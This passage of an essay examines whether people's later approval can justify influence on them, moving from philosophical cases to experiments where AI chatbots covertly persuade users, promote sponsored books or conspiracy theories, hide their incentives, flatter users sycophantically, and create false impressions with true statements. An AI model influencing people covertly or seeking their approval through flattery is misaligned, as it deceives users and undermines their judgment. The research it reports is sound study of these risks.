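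Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse treatment. One is afraid of needles and considers her fear a nuisance. The other is a Christian Scientist whose refusal comes from the faith she has built her life around. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the first patient, but that treating the second is at least more troubling, because it attacks something central to who she is. Their feelings afterwards can't explain this difference. The Christian Scientist's religion may forbid her to accept blood without requiring her to regret having received it, so she might wake up happy.

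Enoch concludes from such cases that consent protects both non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say over one's own affairs. He illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but what goes on his dinner is up to him. Hypothetical consent can satisfy the concern for non-alienation but not the concern for sovereignty, because the person never actually made the decision.

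Later approval is useful in the same limited way. If the student says, on reflection, that the false score didn't conflict with anything he cares about, that is reasonable evidence that the psychologist did not violate his deep commitments. But he was awake and sitting across from her, so she could have asked beforehand whether he would accept being misled, and only agreement in advance respects his sovereignty.

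### Better off, as judged by themselves

A version of this problem arises in the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in *Nudge* (2008) that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They presented this as a limit on paternalism, under which officials should go by people's own judgments of what is good for them, even if the officials have different ideas.

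Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that the test does not specify whether people judge before or after the nudge. Often this makes no difference. Luke, one of his invented characters, has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so he is glad of his doctor's text messages and would have been glad of them beforehand. Jonathan is a harder case because the nudge changed his mind. He used to enjoy making phone calls while driving, but after seeing vivid warnings he can't imagine why anyone would do it.

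Thomas's case is harder still, because he has no settled preference about whether to have a risky operation. He will agree to it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, and he will refuse if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by accepting. He will be equally content either way. Sunstein concedes that the test can't determine which conversation the doctor should have, and that the doctor has to consider Thomas's welfare directly. Sunstein is also uneasy about approval that a nudge has produced, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He still thinks the test rules out nudges whose results people dislike.

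Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts even that Thomas will stay content. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that presents the same facts the other way round, and wish he had refused. His opinion depends on how someone last described the choice to him, so it can't determine how anyone ought to describe it. Sunstein could answer that Thomas has an underlying true preference, which he would reveal if he were fully informed and unbiased. Sugden thinks assuming that such preferences exist has no psychological basis.

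Sugden is right about Thomas, though he agrees that the test works for people like Luke. The test is still seriously limited, because Luke's case was easy. It gives a clear answer when an influence helps people do what they already wanted, but becomes unreliable when the influence changes what they want.

### A woman who is glad she joined

Nora is 26, works as an accountant and is close to her brother. A colleague invites her to a hiking club. The other hikers all belong to a strict religious movement, but they don't mention it for four months, because people who hear about it at the start rarely come back. By the time they tell her, they are her best friends. Three years later she lives in the movement's house, gives it most of her salary and seldom sees her brother. She knows exactly how the hikers recruited her, and she says joining the movement is the best thing that ever happened to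 her.

Nora's approval may be influence-dependent, meaning that she gives it only because the influence changed how she judges it. She thinks well of her recruitment because she believes it brought her to the truth, but the people who recruited her taught her what the truth is. If her colleague had belonged to a rival movement, she might now say the same about being recruited into that movement.

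Approval is weaker evidence that an influence was good if the influence may have changed the values people use to judge it. Suppose half of the influences on a group of people serve their interests. If people approve of 90 percent of the good influences and 30 percent of the bad ones, an approval raises the chance that an influence was good from 50 to 75 percent. Now suppose the bad influences also change people's values, so that people approve of 80 percent of them. An approval then raises the chance only to 53 percent. An objection would still raise the chance that the influence was bad from 50 to 67 percent.

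Approval that depends on the influence being judged is not always a sign that something has gone wrong. Chwang points out that ordinary parents also instill the values by which their children later approve of their upbringing. This complicates Dworkin's wager, because a parent who bets on the child's later approval also shapes the child's judgment. Philosophers have suggested several ways to repair the appeal to later approval, but any repair has to distinguish Nora's recruiters from a good school.

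**Judging by earlier values.** Chwang thinks a person's opinion before brainwashing obviously counts for more than their opinion afterwards. At 26, Nora would have been horrified by her present life, so the hikers fail this test. Unfortunately, so do the warnings that changed Jonathan's mind about phoning while driving, and any friend who talks a man out of the racism he grew up with. The test is also little help with Thomas, who had no earlier preference to consult, or with small children, who have hardly any.

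One could instead follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg and rely on whichever decision the person made most voluntarily. To test this, Chwang imagines a creature that loves its red hat and lives in a mental fog except for five lucid minutes. In those minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and forbids anyone to let it wear the hat again. Chwang isn't sure whether to obey. A large gap between earlier and later opinions is a good reason to investigate what caused the change, but it does not show which opinion is right.

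**Approving of the method.** We could ask Nora whether she approves of the pretense as well as of her new life. She might say that she is glad to be in the movement but that her colleague should have told her what it was. She would then be like the owner of the bag with the scorpion. This question is easy to ask and will reveal many cases in which people approve only of the result. But if the movement teaches that outsiders can't bear the truth all at once, Nora will approve of the pretense too.

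A better question to ask her is whether a rival movement may recruit her young cousin through a fake hiking club. If the idea outrages her, she does not approve of the method and is excusing it because she likes where it led. If she says the rival may do it too, her approval is at least consistent. That approval could still come from what she learned in the house, but a group that wants loyal members has little reason to teach them to tolerate its competitors' tricks.

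One test is whether Nora's approval survives information and time. She could read the movement's accounts and the stories of people who left, live somewhere else for six months, and then be asked again whether she approves. This partly answers Sugden's objection, because an opinion that survives several changes of setting is not just an effect of the last conversation. It would also show whether her approval depended on ignorance or on never being alone.

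But Nora will read the former members' stories in light of what the movement has told her about people who leave. Her approval may also grow firmer over time for bad reasons, since the longer she stays, the less she has to go back to. There is also no neutral place to send her. If she spends the six months with her brother, he will influence her too, and if Sugden is right about hidden preferences, there may be no setting that would reveal her true opinion.

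Nora's approval would be poor evidence that the hikers had done her good if it failed any of these tests, and fairly good evidence if it passed them all. Even then it would not be permission, because the hikers decided for her that she would spend four months among missionaries. The tests also don't settle which ways of producing approval are acceptable. Chwang says brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's reasoning, but he leaves open which other methods are acceptable. Judging the hikers' methods therefore requires looking at whether they told the truth, whether they gave reasons Nora could check, and how hard they made it for her to leave.

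### Resenting a sound influence

Suppose Nora's brother now visits her and tells her openly that he wants her to leave. He shows her financial records which prove that the leaders have spent members' donations on themselves. She confirms that the records are genuine and moves out. She loses all her friends and does not forgive him for years. If later approval determined which influences were acceptable, the hikers' influence would be acceptable and her brother's would not.

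Her resentment is understandable, but it is mostly about the news and what she lost because of it. *Asking before arguing* considers whether one should get consent before arguing, given the worry that even an honest argument can intrude on someone, because people can't choose whether a reason they have understood will affect their beliefs. A decent person would sometimes ask first, such as at a funeral. But resentment afterwards can't be enough to condemn an argument, because then anyone who hated a conclusion could condemn the person who had proved it.

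At other times people have good reason to resent an influence that did them no harm. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which someone borrows a book from an absent colleague. The colleague would gladly have lent it, but resents that nobody asked. He minds that someone else made a decision that was his to make, and his complaint holds even though he would have said yes.

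The political scientist could encounter both kinds of resentment after debriefing the people whose chatbot argued for closing the city center to cars. One participant may be annoyed because the chatbot's figures on air quality were correct and he can no longer enjoy driving to work. Another may still support the closure and think the arguments were good, but be angry that nobody told her the chatbot was trying to persuade her. Both would give the same answer on a form that asks only whether they object, though only the second has a complaint against the researcher.

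## Revealing an AI's hidden influence and asking again

Researchers have begun to run deceptive studies in which an AI covertly influences participants. The researchers then reveal the influence and have participants answer a question or make a choice. They rarely ask directly whether participants approve of the influence, so the responses need careful interpretation.

### A shopping assistant with sponsored books

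In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave participants the same choice before and after the reveal. They recruited 2,012 US residents who often read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalog of 5,495 to receive after the study. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others described their tastes to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it displayed to be sponsored.

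The search page and one version of the chatbot simply listed sponsored books first. In three other versions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. They added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to one of these versions, and in another they told the chatbot to conceal its aim.

After picking a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again. In the table, accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

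| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them | Change in share keeping their book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

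Random picks would have landed on a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time, so a good position on the search page made hardly any difference. Participants whom the chatbot tried to persuade chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as those who used the search page. The chatbot seldom made demonstrably false claims. It praised the sponsored books, but participants were most likely to choose one when it added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Only 22 percent of participants who talked to the plain persuasive version reported noticing any bias.

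Before the reveal, between 30 and 39 percent of participants kept their book, depending on the version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. After the reveal, the share fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 35 percent, among people the chatbot had tried to persuade. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction, which participants largely sustained after learning where it came from.

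But the choice measures how much participants valued the book, not whether they approved of the steering. A reader could be angry with the chatbot and still prefer a novel that sells for about $7 to one dollar. About two thirds of participants had already taken the dollar in the first round, so they had no book to give up in protest. Participants also couldn't swap the book for a different one, which a reader who felt misled would probably have wanted. The software picked the chatbot's sponsored books at random from the five best matches for each request, so on average they suited people as well as the others did. Participants therefore had little reason to give one up, even if they resented how they had come to choose it.

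The 5-point fall is also an average over everyone, including those who chose an unsponsored book, so the fall may have been larger among the people the chatbot steered. If all the change came from the 61 percent who chose a sponsored book, the share keeping their book fell by about 8 points in that group. From a base of 35 percent, that would mean nearly a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book gave it up.

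The participants who had seen the warning and the labels changed their minds as often as the others. They already knew that the chatbot would promote some books, so the debriefing must have added something. Salvi and colleagues suggest that it was more informative than the labels. But it also described the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, and some people may have reacted to that description, which partly answers for them whether they should mind the influence.

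The sample may also have been unusually tolerant of deception, because the researchers recruited only people who had told the survey platform Prolific that they would take part in studies involving it. This advance agreement is good for the participants but leaves out the people most likely to object. After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid out the retail price instead. This doesn't affect the results, because everyone expected to receive the e-books when choosing them.

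### Ratings from people who have not been told

Developers usually learn what people think of an AI's influence from ratings by users who don't know about that influence. Several experiments suggest that these ratings are a poor substitute for asking users whether they endorse the influence once they know about it.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it.

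Participants preferred the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy to the one that debunked it. They rated its arguments higher (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84), said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative and about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. Yet 26.5 percent of its checkable claims were false, more than twice the debunking chatbot's share. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed friendlier because participants had chosen theories they already half believed, so it was agreeing with them.

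After these ratings, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for the conspiracy that the chatbot had misled them. In a second conversation, an AI then rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by about 12 points, then fell to 3.2 points below its starting level after the correction. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior rose from 49 percent to 99 percent, then fell to 10 percent.

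This is much better than the standard debriefings that left people more hesitant about vaccines, probably because the correction addressed every false claim and could answer each person's doubts. But the correction came minutes after the misleading conversation, and some participants may have said what the researchers now wanted to hear.

A correction that leaves people believing a claim less than they did at the start has also persuaded them of something new. That was welcome in this experiment, because a fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false. But there is no correct level of support for closing a city center to cars, for example, and a second AI that argued just as hard for the other side would replace one influence with another.

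Lower ratings don't always expose bad advice either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker or weight-loss medication to choose or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five to eight times, but between 76 and 87 percent of participants still called them helpful. Somewhat more people called the neutral adviser helpful, so the ratings contain some information, but a developer who saw only the 76 percent would probably consider it a good result.

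Experts also overlook this kind of influence. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to identify cause and effect, analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Several analytical decisions had two defensible choices, and for each decision a coin flip determined which choice the agent favored. The agent made an honest case for that choice, and participants did not know about the coin flip. They followed the agent on 86 percent of these decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

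Afterwards, more than half of the experts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. This resembles the choice-blindness experiments, except that the experts had really made the choices and mostly remembered them correctly. They didn't seem to see how much the agent had contributed. If the researchers had asked whether they approved of the agent's influence, many would probably have replied that the agent hadn't influenced them much.

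### Asking whether the hidden incentive was wrong

In two other experiments, researchers told participants the AI's goal and then asked them for a moral judgment. In Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues' *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. For some participants, the AI had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making them more dependent on it or selling them something. For others, it had a hidden incentive meant to benefit them, or none. In some versions, the AI also used what participants had disclosed about their personality and values.

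The consent form told participants that the researchers would not describe everything at the start and would explain more at the end. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An investor, for instance, might rate the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down, but that figure includes people who talked to an AI with no hidden incentive, and anyone who uses a slider twice will move it a little. A clearer sign of influence is that the odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high among people whose AI had a harmful incentive.

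The researchers then revealed the incentive, asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was "morally wrong", and debriefed them fully. They asked about the incentive only once, so the answers can't show whether anyone changed their mind about it. Participants last rated the belief before the incentive was revealed, so the experiment also can't show whether learning about it undid the influence.

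Having an incentive to influence someone is also different from influencing them. A participant may think it wrong for an AI to push paid subscriptions, yet not mind a conversation in which it tried and failed. Another may think it moral for an AI to encourage exercise, but object strongly to its hiding that aim. Shen and colleagues included both well-meant and harmful incentives, so their design could separate these reactions if they also asked participants, "Do you object to the AI's not telling you?"

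Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that reveals manipulation during the conversation. The interface, DISARM, tags manipulative messages, highlights the relevant words, explains the tactic and identifies the incentive it may serve. In their study, 488 people asked an AI with a harmful hidden objective for advice, with or without the interface. People who used it moved 78 percent less towards the AI's objective. They also considered the advice more biased and less useful, and the AI less ethical and less reliable.

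After the conversation, the researchers revealed the hidden incentive, had participants rate the advice again, and asked for a moral judgment of the incentive. Asking for ratings before and after the reveal is better than asking once, because people who first found the advice useful can change their rating when they learn whose interests it served. But even a large drop would not show that the advice was bad, since people may rate sound advice lower simply because they learned that the adviser had a hidden incentive.

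DISARM raises a similar doubt. An interface that keeps labeling messages as manipulative could make people better at judging the AI's arguments, or it could just lead them to ignore the AI. Smith and colleagues could find out which by attaching the same warnings to an AI with a well-meant hidden aim. If people then also moved 78 percent less towards good advice, the interface would be making them distrust the AI without improving their judgment.

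Their interviews with 12 people during the design of the interface show that a disclosure can be too detailed to be useful. Participants hardly used a panel that listed every tactic and incentive, and found it overwhelming. They liked short tags next to the relevant message. One participant had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" but could not say how until a tag named the tactic.

### Telling people beforehand

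A researcher can also reveal an AI's intent to some people before the conversation and compare them with people who weren't told. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Some participants received no disclosure, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These included the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to hide its purpose.

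The chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who got no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw only the label. The similarity isn't surprising, since almost everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI. Among people who had read the instructions, support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. They also rated the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, though they were not significantly angrier.

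The chatbot was identical for all 1,500 people, so the difference in approval came from what they knew about it. Someone who says a conversation was fine without having seen the chatbot's instructions is judging it with a mistaken understanding of what happened.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Telling people that language models can have instructions to persuade, and may present information selectively, reduced persuasion on political topics by about 48 percent. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. However, warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison,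 2026), a short message that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party reduced ChatGPT's ability to correct misconceptions about economic policy by 28 percent.

Warnings don't always have this effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, and belief in the theory still fell by about 9 points. The AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. In the book experiment, sponsored choices fell from 61 percent to 55 percent with the warning and the labels, but the difference could have been due to chance.

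One explanation is that a warning matters most when people can't easily tell good arguments from bad ones. If a chatbot shows that a photograph used to support a conspiracy theory comes from a film, the evidence is just as good even if the chatbot is trying to persuade. If it argues for a housing policy, a listener who knows which side it is on can reasonably assume it has left some points out. This does not explain the book experiment, where people knew about the sponsorship and should have assumed the same. They may have cared too little about the choice to consider what had been left out.

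These results also support warning participants in persuasion studies that a chatbot may be biased, because it can still change their minds when they know this. Researchers need an unwarned group only if they want to measure how much secrecy increases the chatbot's influence.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Most of these conversations lasted a few minutes, and participants had to discuss the topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One was unmodified, and the other covertly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Some users of the unmodified chatbot also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

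The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to persuade, because people seldom ask an assistant about economic policy. In the book experiment, too, the chatbot was a third less persuasive when it had to hide what it was doing. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument.

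The small effect makes such an influence hard to judge in hindsight. Suppose a debriefing tells a participant that her assistant spent two months trying to change her mind. Many people would object to that, with good reason. But if the effect was 1 percentage point, the attempt would not have affected nearly all of those who objected. A participant who approved because she was sure it hadn't affected her would usually be right, but she couldn't know whether she was an exception. Researchers therefore need to ask about the attempt and its effect separately, and only a comparison between groups can show what the effect was.

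### Hindsight feedback in training

Developers have considered using hindsight to train AI models as well as to judge them. They usually train models on ratings from people who have not yet acted on the advice. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant whether a cheap laptop can edit video. The assistant confidently says yes, and the shopper gives the answer five stars. The laptop freezes two days later, after the rating has already been used to train the model to be confident.

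In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what would plausibly happen after a conversation, such as the shopper trying to edit a video, and an evaluator rates the advice after seeing that outcome. In simulated consultations about shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained on these ratings served users' actual goals better than models trained on immediate ratings. Training on immediate ratings could make users more satisfied even as they got less of what they wanted.

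An immediate rating depends on the user's forecast of how things will turn out, and the assistant can make that forecast more favorable just by sounding optimistic. A rating given after the outcome no longer depends on the forecast. The researchers argue that this benefit can survive even when the model itself simulates the outcome.

In a later paper from the same year, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and other colleagues found that training on human feedback made models more careless about the truth. One form was paltering, which means creating a false impression with true statements. Hindsight about outcomes helps less against paltering when the buyer never discovers what was missing. A reader who enjoys a sponsored novel will rate the recommendation highly, even if the chatbot talked them out of a book they never read and would have liked much more.

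RLHS therefore covers only part of hindsight endorsement. It shows evaluators the consequences of the advice, but not how the assistant influenced the decision. Like Sunstein's test for nudges, it also works best when the influence doesn't change what people want.

If a developer responded by simulating a full debriefing and training the model on whether people then approve, the training would reward whatever produces approval, including influence that changes how people judge the influence. If 90 percent of people approve of a helpful answer and 95 percent approve of one that subtly flatters them into approving, training will favor the flattering answer. Hindsight endorsement is more trustworthy as a check on a model that wasn't trained to obtain it, just as a teacher learns more from an exam when students haven't seen the questions.

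### The steps of a hindsight check

These experiments include most parts of a proper check, but none is complete. The political scientist's study can serve as an example. Half of her 400 participants talked to a chatbot that covertly argued for closing the city center to cars, and the other half talked to a neutral one.

The political scientist has to begin by defining the influence precisely: what the chatbot did, in which direction, by what means, and how much difference it made. Participants can't tell her this, as the data analysts who repeated their agent's arguments show. Software that looks for manipulative language can't either. Shen and colleagues tried several automated detectors on their conversations, and nearly all were useless for predicting how far people's beliefs had moved. She needs the random assignment to measure the influence. If support rose 0.5 points more on a seven-point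 scale than it did among people who talked to the neutral chatbot, she should ask about that difference.

Next she shows each participant the chatbot's instructions, a few places where it followed them, the participant's own ratings before and after, and the average difference of 0.5 points. A general announcement like the one people on r/ChangeMyView received would not be enough. She should keep the wording neutral and admit that she can't say how much of any one person's change was due to the chatbot.

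Then she corrects any false claims, as in any good debriefing. If the chatbot's claims were all true, she adds what it left out, such as that some shops lost customers in a city that tried a closure. Influence through selective facts is harder to correct. In a further experiment by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot told to use only accurate arguments still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. The political scientist should stop once participants have both sides and not try to return their support to its old level.

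After that she waits. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A participant asked after a month therefore judges the chatbot with less than half of its effect remaining, though what remains may be the part that has become connected to their other beliefs. If she also asked everyone on the day of the conversation, a large change in their answers suggests that the conversation partly produced their early approval.

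She should ask about the influence itself, not about something it produced. She could ask whether it was acceptable for the chatbot to argue for the closure without saying so. To find out whether people are only defending the conclusion, she could also ask, as with Nora's cousin, whether it would have been acceptable for the chatbot to argue against the closure in the same way.

Finally, she offers a remedy that fits the influence. If someone signed a petition because of what the chatbot told them, deleting their data is not enough, and she should also tell them how to remove their name. In the book experiment, a suitable remedy would have been a new search without sponsored books. Offering a remedy also helps test participants' approval. If many say they don't mind the influence but want to choose again, their approval is probably weak evidence that the influence was acceptable.

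### A comparison group

Suppose the political scientist carries out all these steps, and 80 percent of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot say that what it did was acceptable. The chatbot may have helped to produce this apparently strong endorsement. It argued that the city center urgently needs cleaner air, and anyone who came to believe this has a reason to forgive the chatbot for arguing so hard.

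So she gives the same disclosure to the 200 people who talked to the neutral chatbot. They read what the other chatbot did, see the same instructions, examples and corrections, wait the same amount of time and answer the same question. Only 45 percent of them find the influence acceptable. Because assignment to the chatbots was random, the two groups should have had similar standards at the start. The difference of 35 percentage points is influence-dependent approval, meaning approval that the influence may have produced.

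With 200 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 26 to 44 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about 17 to 53 points.

The difference doesn't show which people approved because of the influence. Of every 100 people who talked to the persuasive chatbot, 80 approved, and about 45 would have approved without the influence, so it won over at least 35. It could have won over as many as 55 if it also put off 20 people who would otherwise have approved.

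The 35 points could have causes other than the argument for the closure. Aitkenhead and Dordoy found in 1985 that people who only read about a deception tend to be less tolerant of it than people who have been through it. The influenced group may approve more just because they remember a pleasant fifteen minutes. To test this, the political scientist could add a group whose chatbot covertly argued against the closure, and ask them too whether it was acceptable to argue covertly for it. This group would also have been through a covert argument, but one that gave them no reason to favor the closure. If 60 percent of them said yes, at least 15 of the 35 points would come from the experience itself, and at most 20 from having heard the case for the closure.

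People might also approve because they learned something. If the air really is bad, a person who knows this might reasonably be more tolerant of a chatbot that says so. To test this, the political scientist could show the same arguments openly to another group, with a note that they come from one side, and then describe the covert chatbot. If approval in this group rises from 45 to 75 percent, the arguments explain most of the difference, and secrecy wasn't needed. She would still have to decide whether the arguments are any good, because a false but convincing claim about air quality could raise approval just as much.

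She also has to track who drops out while she waits. Suppose 30 of the 200 influenced people never reply, and 80 percent of the remaining 170 approve. If those 30 would all have objected, the true approval rate is 68 percent, and the difference from the comparison group shrinks to 23 points, assuming nobody dropped out of that group.

If approval were 80 percent in both groups, she would have much better evidence that people accept the method by standards the chatbot did not give them. But 40 of the 200 people would still have objected to what the chatbot did to them, and they should get the remedy whatever the others think.

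## Where the comparison fails for AI assistants used by millions

Suppose a company makes its AI assistant a little warmer, so that it agrees with people more readily and criticizes them more gently. Nobody at the company wants to change anyone's opinions, early users like the update, and 100 million people soon have it. Some of them become overconfident.

When a committee lets a psychologist deceive students, it relies on several conditions. The study can't be done without the deception, someone with no stake in the study has approved it, and the psychologist knows what she did, when it ended and whom to tell. The warmer assistant meets hardly any of these conditions.

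### Most products don't need secrecy

A psychologist who lies to participants about their quiz scores does so because the study would not work otherwise. A company whose new AI assistant agrees with users more readily does not have this excuse, because it can announce the change and let people keep the old version.

An assistant that is open about its aims may lose some influence. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions changed their views about half as much as the others. But secrecy seems to add little when the assistant has good evidence. *Just the Facts* also tested a chatbot without instructions to persuade. It only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, yet belief in conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the chatbot that was trying to persuade. If a company can correct misconceptions this way, it doesn't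 need a hidden aim or an aim to persuade.

Product tests are an exception, because people who know they have the warmer version of an assistant may rate it differently, so the company has a reason not to tell them until the test is over. It could still ask users whether they want to take part in tests whose details they will learn later. In an example from HHS guidance, researchers film pedestrians while changing the timing of a Walk/Don't Walk signal, and the study is exempt from review only if the pedestrians agreed beforehand. Someone whose assistant changes while they are planning dinner is in much the same position.

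Disclosure has limits too, because people can recognize an influence without resisting it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked stocks with help from an AI that sometimes worked their personal details into its arguments. Participants noticed this without being told and acknowledged that it influenced them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that secretly adapted to participants' bodily signals. After the researchers revealed this, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes did not change correspondingly. The reveal always came halfway through, so participants may have rated the chatbot lower partly because they were getting tired of it.

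### The company judges its own influence

A psychologist who wants her study approved has to convince a committee that gains nothing from it. The Common Rule does not require a company to take an ordinary product change, such as making an assistant warmer, to an ethics committee, and the people who decide whether the change is acceptable work for the company that profits from it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, show how strong the temptation is to make AI sycophantic, or prone to agreeing with and flattering its users. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI or a more critical one. Those who got the sycophantic AI rated its answers about 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

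The company could reply that users are entitled to what they like. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A choice between alternatives is better evidence of what users like than a star rating. But participants chose after short conversations, and those who preferred the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that it gave the most objective advice.

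Evidence from real use also supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They call this disempowerment potential. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

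Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were again above average when users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written for them and then regretting it. People can object to an influence when they see and dislike its consequences, but someone who now believes the conspiracy theory has no reason to complain, so their approval may well be influence-dependent.

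The ratings have other possible explanations. The classifiers partly used expressions of regret to identify distorted actions, so low ratings for those conversations are to be expected. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and a user may have liked a different part of it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more critical answer.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) could compare four versions of the same model because they randomly assigned people to them. Across two studies, 398 people discussed policy with one version or got feedback from it on their emails. In separate tests, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 percent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Participants found the accuracy-first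 version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and rated the most sycophantic one about the same as the ordinary one.

The participants never saw the factual tests, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. But a company relying on these ratings would have no reason to choose the accurate version and little reason to avoid the worst one.

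Users' ratings don't have to determine how a model behaves. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave an assistant 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and, for each, picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model neither favored them, as users apparently do, nor selected against them.

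### Nobody knows what to reveal, or when

A debriefing requires a list of what the researchers did, and the company has no such list for the warmer assistant. Sharma and colleagues found that when conversations distorted users' view of reality, the AI had usually confirmed what users already suspected rather than inventing something. Users then asked for more confirmation and built on it, sometimes over dozens of exchanges. The company may have no single false statement to retract, and the user supplied part of the argument.

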